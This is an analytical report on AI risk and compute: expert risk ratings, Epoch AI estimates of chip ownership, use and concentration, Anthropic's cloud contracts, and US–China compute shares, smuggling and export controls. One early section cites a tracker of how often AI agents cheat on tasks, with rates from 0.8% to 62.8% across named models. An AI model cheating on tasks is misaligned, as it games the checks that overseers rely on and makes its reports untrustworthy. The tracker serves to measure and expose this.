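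Experts regard competition as one of the most serious AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts see one another's anonymous reasoning between survey rounds and can revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds on a scale from 1 (negligible harm) to 5 (catastrophic). "Competitive dynamics" tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest score, 3.49.

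On average, the experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions (95 per cent interval 12.0 to 21.6). The definition of catastrophe covered very different outcomes, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical precautions in place, the estimate fell to between 5 and 10 per cent.

The study is weak evidence that rivalry lowers caution, because it defines competitive dynamics as developers or states racing in a way that increases the risk of releasing unsafe systems, which already includes that effect. The experts judged how bad such a race would be and were not asked to test whether it makes developers careless.

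In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that almost none acknowledged competitive dynamics as a risk. The sample excludes developers that were not publicly listed, such as Anthropic, whose policy discusses this risk at length. A company may also be aware of a risk that its annual report doesn't mention.

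### Two Google models

Tests of finished models come closer to measuring results. In early December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
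| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, which suggests that pressure on a company does not by itself determine how its models behave. The two models belong to different generations, and Flash is Google's cheaper line, so differences in training or ability may explain much of the gap. Competition could still affect individual products, for example if Google spends less on safety training for models that compete on price. Testing that would require Google's safety training budget for each model.

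OpenAI and Anthropic are each other's closest rivals, yet their models cheated least, which also fits poorly with the argument that racing weakens safety. But customers want agents that do the work they are given, so competition may reward this kind of safety. A low cheating rate doesn't show that a developer is equally careful about rare disasters.

### No developer without rivals

Researchers can't measure the effect of competition by comparing frontier developers that have rivals with similar ones that don't, because every frontier developer has rivals. Comparing a frontier developer such as Anthropic with a company outside the frontier such as Cohere can't isolate the effect either, because the two differ in money, staff and the danger of their models.

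The best substitute is to compare one company at different times. OpenAI had a long lead when it released GPT-4, but the testing periods published for GPT-4 and for later models measure different things, so they can't show whether testing time fell as rivals came closer. Besides facing closer rivals, OpenAI grew, released models more often and gained experience in testing them. It adopted its first safety framework nine months after GPT-4 came out, so by that measure its caution increased as its lead shrank.

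## Which companies own and use AI compute

Five large technology companies own most of the world's AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the biggest users, own almost none and rent what they need. Measures of how concentrated compute is therefore differ depending on whether they count owners or users.

### How Epoch AI estimates ownership

Chip makers don't publish what each customer bought, so Epoch AI works it out from sales. For Nvidia, the largest maker, the estimate has four steps:

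1. Take the revenue from AI chips that Nvidia reports each quarter and divide it between chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors.
2. Divide each model's revenue by an estimated price to get a number of chips.
3. Allocate those chips to buyers according to their shares of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.
4. Convert each buyer's chips to H100e.

The third step involves the most judgment. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounted for 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, Meta for about 13, Amazon and Google for about 9 each, and Oracle for 7 to 8. It started with analysts' estimates, most of them from 2024, and adjusted them to fit Nvidia's statements and the companies' capital spending.

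Hyperscalers also pay an estimated 5 to 10 per cent less than other buyers, so a dollar buys them more chips than the average price implies:

adjustment = (1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

Here h is the hyperscalers' share of sales and d is their discount. If h is 50 per cent and d is 10 per cent, the adjustment is 0.95 / 0.9, or about 1.056.

Suppose Nvidia earned $10 billion in a quarter from a chip with an average price of $40,000. It would have sold 250,000 of them. A hyperscaler that accounted for a fifth of that revenue would have bought 50,000 at the average price, or about 52,800 after the adjustment. If the chip were the GB200, which counts as 2.53 H100s, the hyperscaler would have added about 134,000 H100e.

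Epoch AI assigns all of Google's own chips (TPUs) to Google through 2025 and all of Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon. To divide AMD's chips among owners, it relies mainly on one research firm's figures for 2024. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and least confident in those for Trainium.

Epoch AI's estimate of the chips owned by CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, can be checked independently against revenue. Epoch AI based the estimate on the power capacity CoreWeave publishes for its data centres. At typical rental prices, those chips would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. This supports the method of converting power to chips, but it doesn't test the estimates of the hyperscalers' shares, which matter much more.

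### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. An earlier version of the estimate showed a similar rise, from about 60 per cent to about two-thirds.

Google owns the most AI compute, about 5 million H100e or roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes about three-quarters of Google's compute to TPUs. Google owns less Nvidia compute than Meta.

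The biggest owners outside the five have much less compute. CoreWeave had about 850,000 H100e at the end of 2025, roughly 4 per cent of the total, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000. The rest belongs to Chinese companies, dozens of smaller cloud providers, businesses that buy their own chips, and research laboratories.

Some evidence suggests the rise may not continue. Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026, and Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the five companies' share of Nvidia's sales for that quarter to 53 per cent. One quarter is too short to establish a change of direction, but it shows that the share can fall.

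Epoch AI uses "ownership" more loosely than is usual in company accounts. It attributes jointly owned chips to the technology company that controls them, even if outside investors paid for part of the data centre.

### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. The last two columns below are calculated from Epoch's median estimates.

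| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% range | Share of the five | Share of 16 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 6.2% |
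| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| Total | 6,127,000 | | 100% | 38.3% |

The ranges are wide because each estimate starts from different evidence. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that capacity to a number of chips. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, gives 1.64 million H100e, which is close to the power-based estimate.

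Anthropic's figure rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a reason to make its rival look small, and Epoch AI widened the range to allow for error. Anthropic's cloud bill was only about 42 per cent of OpenAI's in 2025, but the memo implies that Anthropic had about 75 per cent as much power as OpenAI. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference.

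For Google DeepMind, the difficulty is separating the laboratory from its parent company:

4.98 million H100e owned by Google × 69% in operation × 46% used by DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million

The last percentage could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 67. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but that half includes both outside customers and companies using DeepMind's Gemini models. Meta's figure is similarly uncertain because Meta also uses AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

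OpenAI's small lead over DeepMind is therefore well within the margin of error. Anthropic was almost certainly behind OpenAI. A later run of Epoch AI's model raised the estimate for SpaceXAI to 635,000, but SpaceXAI remains fifth.

### Two totals, two verdicts

The last two columns give very different values of the HHI. Among the five developers alone, it is:

28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,200

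That is above the 1,800 threshold in the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 US merger guidelines. The FTC, a US competition regulator, has confirmed that the guidelines are still in effect.

The second calculation uses all the AI compute in operation. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the operating total at about 16 million if installation takes three months. The same five developers then contribute:

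10.9² + 9.9² + 7.4² + 6.2² + 3.8² ≈ 325

This is only part of the worldwide HHI, because other users hold the remaining 62 per cent of compute. If none of them is bigger than OpenAI, they can add at most about 645, for a total of 970. If installation takes six months, the operating total drops to 12 million H100e, the five developers' share rises to 51 per cent, and the maximum HHI rises to about 1,240, still well below 1,800.

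The first result was bound to exceed the threshold because the calculation includes only five developers. The HHI for five firms is at least 2,000, which is the score when all have equal shares. Better data would hardly change the result, since moving DeepMind to the top of its range raises the HHI only to about 2,450.

Under the guidelines, a hypothetical merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would be presumed harmful if the market were the five developers, but not if it were all operating compute. A merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the two firms' shares. Among the five developers, the increase would be about 1,100 points, far above the 100-point threshold for highly concentrated markets. Across all operating compute, it would be about 160 points, but that market would not be highly concentrated, and the merged firm's 18 per cent share would be below the separate 30 per cent limit.

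Neither total is clearly right. The worldwide total makes sense if chips can easily move from other work to frontier AI. Meta could in principle move chips from its advertising systems to its laboratory, and a new developer could rent chips that now run image generators. The narrower total makes more sense if long contracts and existing businesses keep those chips in their current uses. But it leaves out Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, whose models are only months behind, so 2,200 probably overstates concentration among companies building advanced models.

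Ownership falls between the two. Google holds 25 per cent, and the other four hyperscalers together hold 46 per cent. If those four held equal shares, the squared shares of all five would sum to 25² + 4 × 11.5², or about 1,150. Any unequal split would give a higher figure.

### Renting from rivals

Shares of use do not show that some developers depend on their competitors for compute. The main known contracts include these:

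| Customer | Supplier | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google | At least $121.3 billion |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110.0 billion |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month, to May 2029 |
| Google | SpaceX | $920 million a month, from October 2026 |
| Meta | Google | Reportedly $10 billion over six years |

The first three figures, from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, total $276.2 billion. Anthropic must pay this minimum even if it doesn't use the capacity, but only as the suppliers deliver it, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Google, which owns a competing frontier developer, accounts for 44 per cent of the minimum.

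Larger totals for Anthropic's compute bill include less certain spending. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the company's maximum planned spending. The $750 billion total in *Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX’s AI Profit* (Parekh, 2026) includes up to $150 billion of deals still under negotiation.

SpaceX trains its own Grok models but rents the whole of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. By mid-2026 it had about 1.4 million H100 equivalents (H100e) and was renting roughly 300,000 of them to Anthropic. Google's contract with SpaceX covers another 110,000 chips, or about 280,000 H100e if they are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, as Epoch AI presumes.

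Even Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, was therefore short of it. Google is paying about $11.50 per chip per hour, if the contract covers only the chips. In an August 2025 survey, the research firm SemiAnalysis put the price of a comparable Blackwell chip at $3.30 per hour. The comparison is rough because contracts differ in length and in what they include, but it suggests that SpaceX could charge rivals high prices.

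Suppliers also invest in their customers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all own part of Anthropic, Fortune reports. In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. An investor can therefore get some of its money back as revenue.

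*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes more of these ties, based on the filing's exhibits. Google can make $30 billion of funding conditional on Anthropic's revenue, and Amazon caps its stake at 12 per cent. Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce TPUs, is financing Anthropic's chip rent with $42 billion of notes at 9 per cent interest. The interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash, so Anthropic would owe about $54 billion if the full amount were outstanding for three years with no repayments.

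A supplier that is also a rival could give its own laboratory the best chips first or raise prices when a contract ends. But Google earns rent from Anthropic and owns shares in it, so Google profits when Anthropic does well. Anthropic can also negotiate better terms by making its suppliers compete. Morningstar says Anthropic has more room for error than smaller developers because it has spread its compute over several providers, but adds that contracted capacity may not yet have power or permits.

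Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* points out that either side can cancel the SpaceX contract before its end date. If SpaceX took the chips back for its own models, Anthropic would have to replace about 300,000 H100e, equal to a quarter of all the compute it used at the end of 2025.

Anthropic is also starting to own chips. It ordered $21 billion of TPUs through Broadcom, and Epoch AI expects about 600,000 of them to be delivered in 2026. At 2.3 H100e each, these would provide 1.38 million H100e, more than Anthropic's total compute use a year earlier. Assigning every TPU to Google, which was reasonable for 2025, would therefore be wrong for 2026.

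### The supply chain

All these companies buy from a much smaller group of suppliers. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, about 65 per cent of all AI compute sold. Google's TPUs made up nearly 20 per cent and have grown quickly since. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

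The chip designers in turn rely on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make the processors and join them to memory, a step called advanced packaging. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took about 80 to 85 per cent of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging and nearly all high-bandwidth memory in late 2025. It puts their share of the most advanced processor capacity at only about 11 per cent in 2024 and 2025.

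The low figure for processors matters because phone and computer makers use the same production lines, so AI companies could outbid them for more capacity. AI companies have no similar reserve of memory to draw on, because all three makers had effectively sold out. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines.

These figures allow a rough comparison of concentration at each stage:

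| Stage | HHI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compute use | 325 to 970 | Five developers, plus other users no larger than OpenAI |
| Chip ownership | At least 1,150 | Five hyperscalers |
| High-bandwidth memory | At least 3,333 | Three makers, if they supply the whole market |
| Chip design | At least 4,200 | Nvidia's share alone |
| Advanced packaging for leading AI chips | Close to 10,000 | TSMC |

Chip suppliers are much more concentrated than the companies that use their chips. The numbers therefore support the concern that a few suppliers could cut off compute more strongly than the concern that a few developers control it.

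Concentration at one stage can also reduce concentration at another. Nvidia invests in smaller cloud companies so that a few powerful buyers don't dominate its market. Its dominance in chip design may therefore be one reason chip ownership is not more concentrated.

### Why a few companies hold so much

Large buyers get cheaper compute, but their discount of 5 to 10 per cent on Nvidia chips is too small to explain much of the concentration in compute. Companies can save more by designing their own chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's TPUv7 costs 44 per cent less per hour to own and run than an Nvidia GB200 of similar speed. But a chip programme is a fixed cost, so it makes sense only for a company that will use hundreds of thousands of the chips.

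Cash probably matters more. Microsoft's capital spending was about $110 billion in 2025, Google's about $90 billion and Meta's $72 billion. Not all of this spending went to AI, but Microsoft's total was nearly seven times OpenAI's cloud bill. Epoch AI expects worldwide capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. The hyperscalers leading this spending now put most of their operating profits into it, so they cannot keep increasing it at the same pace without borrowing or earning more.

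CoreWeave shows that a newcomer can still enter the market. It had 17,000 chips in 2022 and about 520,000 by the end of 2025. But one customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72 per cent of its revenue in 2025. A smaller company can build at this scale if a hyperscaler promises to rent the capacity, but it then depends on a company it competes with.

Developers without a rich parent company need revenue or investors to pay for compute. Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and 55 per cent of its revenue a year later, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Its revenue had grown faster than the cost of the capacity it had already committed to buy. Compute would take up a larger share of revenue if sales fell, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026)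 notes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). A long slump would probably shift ownership of compute further towards the hyperscalers, because expensive financing does more harm to companies that borrow or sell shares to buy chips than to those that pay from profits.

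It had not cut the leading developers off from funding, however. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November, in the middle of the fall, as Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The record proceeds would cover less than a third of the minimum Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

### Could two developers take most of the total?

OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. In its May 2026 article, Epoch AI asked what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20 per cent between them and these rates continued:

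share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The second column below follows that formula. The third assumes instead that the two developers grow only a tenth faster than the total.

| Years | Growing a third faster | Growing a tenth faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 22% |
| 2 | 36% | 24% |
| 3 | 47% | 27% |
| 4 | 63% | 29% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |

Epoch AI rounds the five-year result to about 80 per cent and calls the exercise a "naïve illustration". The projection can't hold for much longer than five years, because the share would pass 100 per cent before the end of the sixth.

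There are good reasons to expect some increase. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 figure. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend $6 billion in the second quarter, nearly as much as in all of 2025. Both companies' sales were growing quickly enough to attract more funding.

But the result is extremely sensitive to the gap in growth rates, as the third column shows, and that gap is estimated from very few years of data. The two developers would also find it harder to outgrow the total as their share of it rose. At 20 per cent they can expand by renting chips that would otherwise go to someone else, but at 80 per cent nearly all their growth has to come from new production.

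Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling compute every year after 2027 would require capital spending to more than double annually, even with better chips. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to over $4 trillion in 2029, or nearly 4 per cent of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Investors or shortages of memory and packaging could stop the expansion sooner.

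Rivals may also continue to compete. Google can keep more of its chips for DeepMind, Meta is spending heavily to catch up, and demand for open-weight models supports many smaller users.

The two developers' share is projected to reach about 27 per cent by the end of 2026. The next year-end estimates will be only a weak early test of that projection, because the share at the end of 2025 is uncertain. It was 18 per cent if 16 million H100e were operating and 24 per cent if only 12 million were, a gap almost as large as the increase projected for all of 2026.

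## How AI compute is divided between countries

The five hyperscalers that own most AI compute are all American, but they have data centres abroad and rent chips to foreign customers. A country's share of compute can therefore mean the chips its companies own, the chips inside its borders or the chips its companies use. Researchers have reasonable data on ownership and location but very little on use.

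| Basis of the estimate | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips | End of 2025 | At least 78% | Just over 5% |
| Where customs and production records place them | Since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Which large clusters researchers could identify | Early 2025 | About 75% | About 15% |

The 78 per cent adds CoreWeave and xAI to the hyperscalers' 71 per cent and leaves out smaller American owners.

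### From 5 per cent to 10

Epoch AI's ownership figure for China counts the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China bought. It leaves out smuggled chips, chips from smaller Chinese makers and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. By this count, all Chinese companies combined own less compute than any one of the top American hyperscalers, and their share has fallen over time.

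The customs-based figures come from a database that Epoch AI released in October 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 10 per cent of the compute added since 2022 ended up in China, including chips China made itself. Customs records are useful because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most shipments start there. The American share reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the database. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, so the average chip there is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

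Smuggling and the smaller Chinese makers can explain the difference between 5 and 10 per cent. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, and just over 5 per cent of that is roughly 1.1 million:

1.1 million owned + 0.66 million smuggled + 0.2 million from smaller makers ≈ 2 million H100e

That is about 10 per cent of the world total, but the match is partly luck. The smuggling figure, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), has a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, which would put China's share between 8 and 14 per cent. The customs data also run into 2026, and it is unclear how many smuggled chips they already include. Smugglers have to hide a shipment from the exporting country, but selling restricted chips is legal in China, so smuggled chips can appear in Chinese import records.

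These shares are measured in H100e, which probably understates what China can do with its chips. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US rules on sales to China, and Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of them. The H20 has only 15 per cent of an H100's arithmetic speed, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that its fast memory may make it better than an H100 at running finished models.

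### Data centres that researchers can see

The older split of 75 and 15 per cent comes from a list of known AI supercomputers, which in March 2025 covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Its compilers thought the national shares were broadly representative, but small differences in coverage can distort them. For example, if China had 10 per cent of the world's compute, a list that covered 22.5 per cent of Chinese compute and 14 per cent of everyone else's would put China's share at 15 per cent.

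The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's cluster data up to July 2025, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because little information about Chinese systems is public. A list that understates China's total can still overstate its share if it misses a larger proportion of the compute in other countries. Some of the fall in China's share from 15 to 10 per cent may be real, given that its share of ownership also declined.

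Observation works better for a single site. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it had 81,000 H100e in August 2026. Analysts look at satellite images for signs that a building is running, such as blurred fan blades on the cooling towers, water vapour and parked cars. One building had its cooling towers by March 2026, but no vapour was visible and a crane was still overhead, so the analysts didn't count it until May. They estimate the site's power from its cooling equipment, and its compute from that power and the chips Huawei had available.

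Horinger has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. It holds only about 4 per cent of the 2 million H100e estimated above. China's compute seems to be spread over many sites, so comparing Horinger with Colossus 2 exaggerates how far China is behind in total.

### Counting smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. Researchers estimate how many chips reach China despite the rules by looking at where chips leave legal supply chains and where dealers in China sell them.

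By the end of 2025, indictments and press investigations had identified diverted or missing chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s. Two cases make up about nine-tenths of that total. Prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could locate about 86,000. The other 50,000 may not be in China. The US Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies on 23 November 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

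The known cases then have to stand in for the unknown ones:

total smuggled = known chips that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that anyone detected

If 150,000 H100e from the known cases reached China, the total smuggled there would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent, 600,000 at 25 per cent and 1.5 million at 10 per cent. Epoch AI uses these as its high, middle and low detection rates. The middle rate is an educated guess based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives a median of about 530,000 H100e.

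The estimate from the Chinese end multiplies the number of dealers by their average sales. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers for that year, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips, and then allowed for chips that bypass dealers. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100e.

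Epoch AI averaged the two estimates to get 660,000. This also narrowed the range, which is justified only if the estimates' errors are mostly independent. The two estimates share some cases, so the range should probably be wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concluded that smuggling had probably significantly undermined the controls. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate to reach 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method. A single case can also change these estimates a lot. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of the Supermicro charges.

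Trade statistics provide a separate check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. This estimate is rough because some servers contain no AI chips and trade records can differ for reasons other than smuggling, such as goods passing through a third country. The difference may also include chips from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, so adding it to them could count some chips twice.

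### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Until November 2026, US rules generally allowed a Chinese company to rent chips in, say, Malaysia that it could not legally import. Ownership data assign those chips to the cloud company and customs data assign them to Malaysia, so neither counts them as Chinese. ChinaTalk tried to include them:

| Source of compute | Median (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
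| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The chips inside China come to about 1.8 million H100e, or 9 per cent of the world total, which is close to the customs-based share. Adding rented chips raises the total to about 2.8 million, or 14 per cent. A second ChinaTalk article estimated the total from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also got about 2.8 million. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident only that the number is right to within a factor of ten.

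Rented compute is the largest item and has the weakest evidence. ChinaTalk added up known projects, then applied a multiplier to account for projects that nobody has found. The largest known project is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving Oracle and ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would answer.

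People also disagree about how useful the rented chips are. According to ChinaTalk, the delay in sending data between China and a foreign data centre probably rules out large training runs. This seems doubtful, because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another. One reader pointed out in reply that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

On 15 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, BIS (2026), announced a rule to restrict remote renting of American chips. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026)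 reported a 90-day delay. Licence applications might give officials some of the data that ChinaTalk couldn't get.

### What China makes itself

Huawei is China's leading maker of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much slower, so its output would equal 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. At the upper end of the estimate, the figure is 6 per cent.

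The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies have only begun to make in quantity. Of the 1.5 million chips, about 240,000 will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind, and the rest will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then relied on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. If it smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home in 2028, its output would rise to about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

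The division of compute after 2028 is less certain. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would still be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028, but at least twelve times Huawei's own output that year.

For now, China's share of world compute will probably keep falling unless the country imports, smuggles or rents more. Huawei is adding less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia, and a country with 10 per cent of the stock needs about 10 per cent of new supply to keep that share.

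### What export controls explain

The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, according to customs figures. Black-market prices are good evidence that export controls account for some of this gap. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would be unlikely to pay if they could get enough chips legally.

The controls also hold back Chinese chip manufacturing. The United States and its allies won't sell China the most advanced chip-making machines, and without them the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. More money wouldn't solve this quickly, since Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-built alternatives until after 2030.

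Money explains part of the gap in chip purchases between Chinese and American firms. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the gap to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in a single year. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. Even without export controls, the Chinese firms would probably have bought far fewer chips than their American rivals. China has also restricted imports itself, limiting purchases of the H20 chip after Washington lifted its ban on it in July 2025.

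Supporters of the controls therefore have a stronger case on China's ability to make chips than on its total compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that controls have substantially slowed China by raising costs, even though enforcement has been late and leaky, but that they affect a whole industry more than any single training run. That would help explain why Chinese models are only months behind despite having much less compute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

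Opponents, including Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, reply that tighter controls push China to build substitutes sooner. Some evidence supports this. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of compute after H20 exports stopped. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips already run popular models and are beginning to power training runs. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Each project like this also helps Huawei find and fix faults in its software, which is years behind Nvidia's.

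When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, Huawei's own engineers couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. The Chinese government may want self-reliance whatever the US government does. IFP, an American think tank, argues that H200 exports would add to China's compute and do little to slow its domestic chip effort.

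Rhodium Group modelled the possible effects of the two policies, comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including rented chips.

| US policy | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent through American hyperscalers | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

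These scenarios allow a rough test of the substitution argument. If strict controls were the only reason Chinese production grew quickly, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, so the controls would have gained the United States nothing by then. In 2027, however, the gap would be 12-fold under strict controls and 7-fold under the looser policy. If Chinese production would grow at the same rate either way, strict controls would leave a wider gap throughout. The argument against controls is therefore much stronger for someone who cares about the 2030s than for someone who thinks the next two years will be decisive.

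### Europe and the rest of the world

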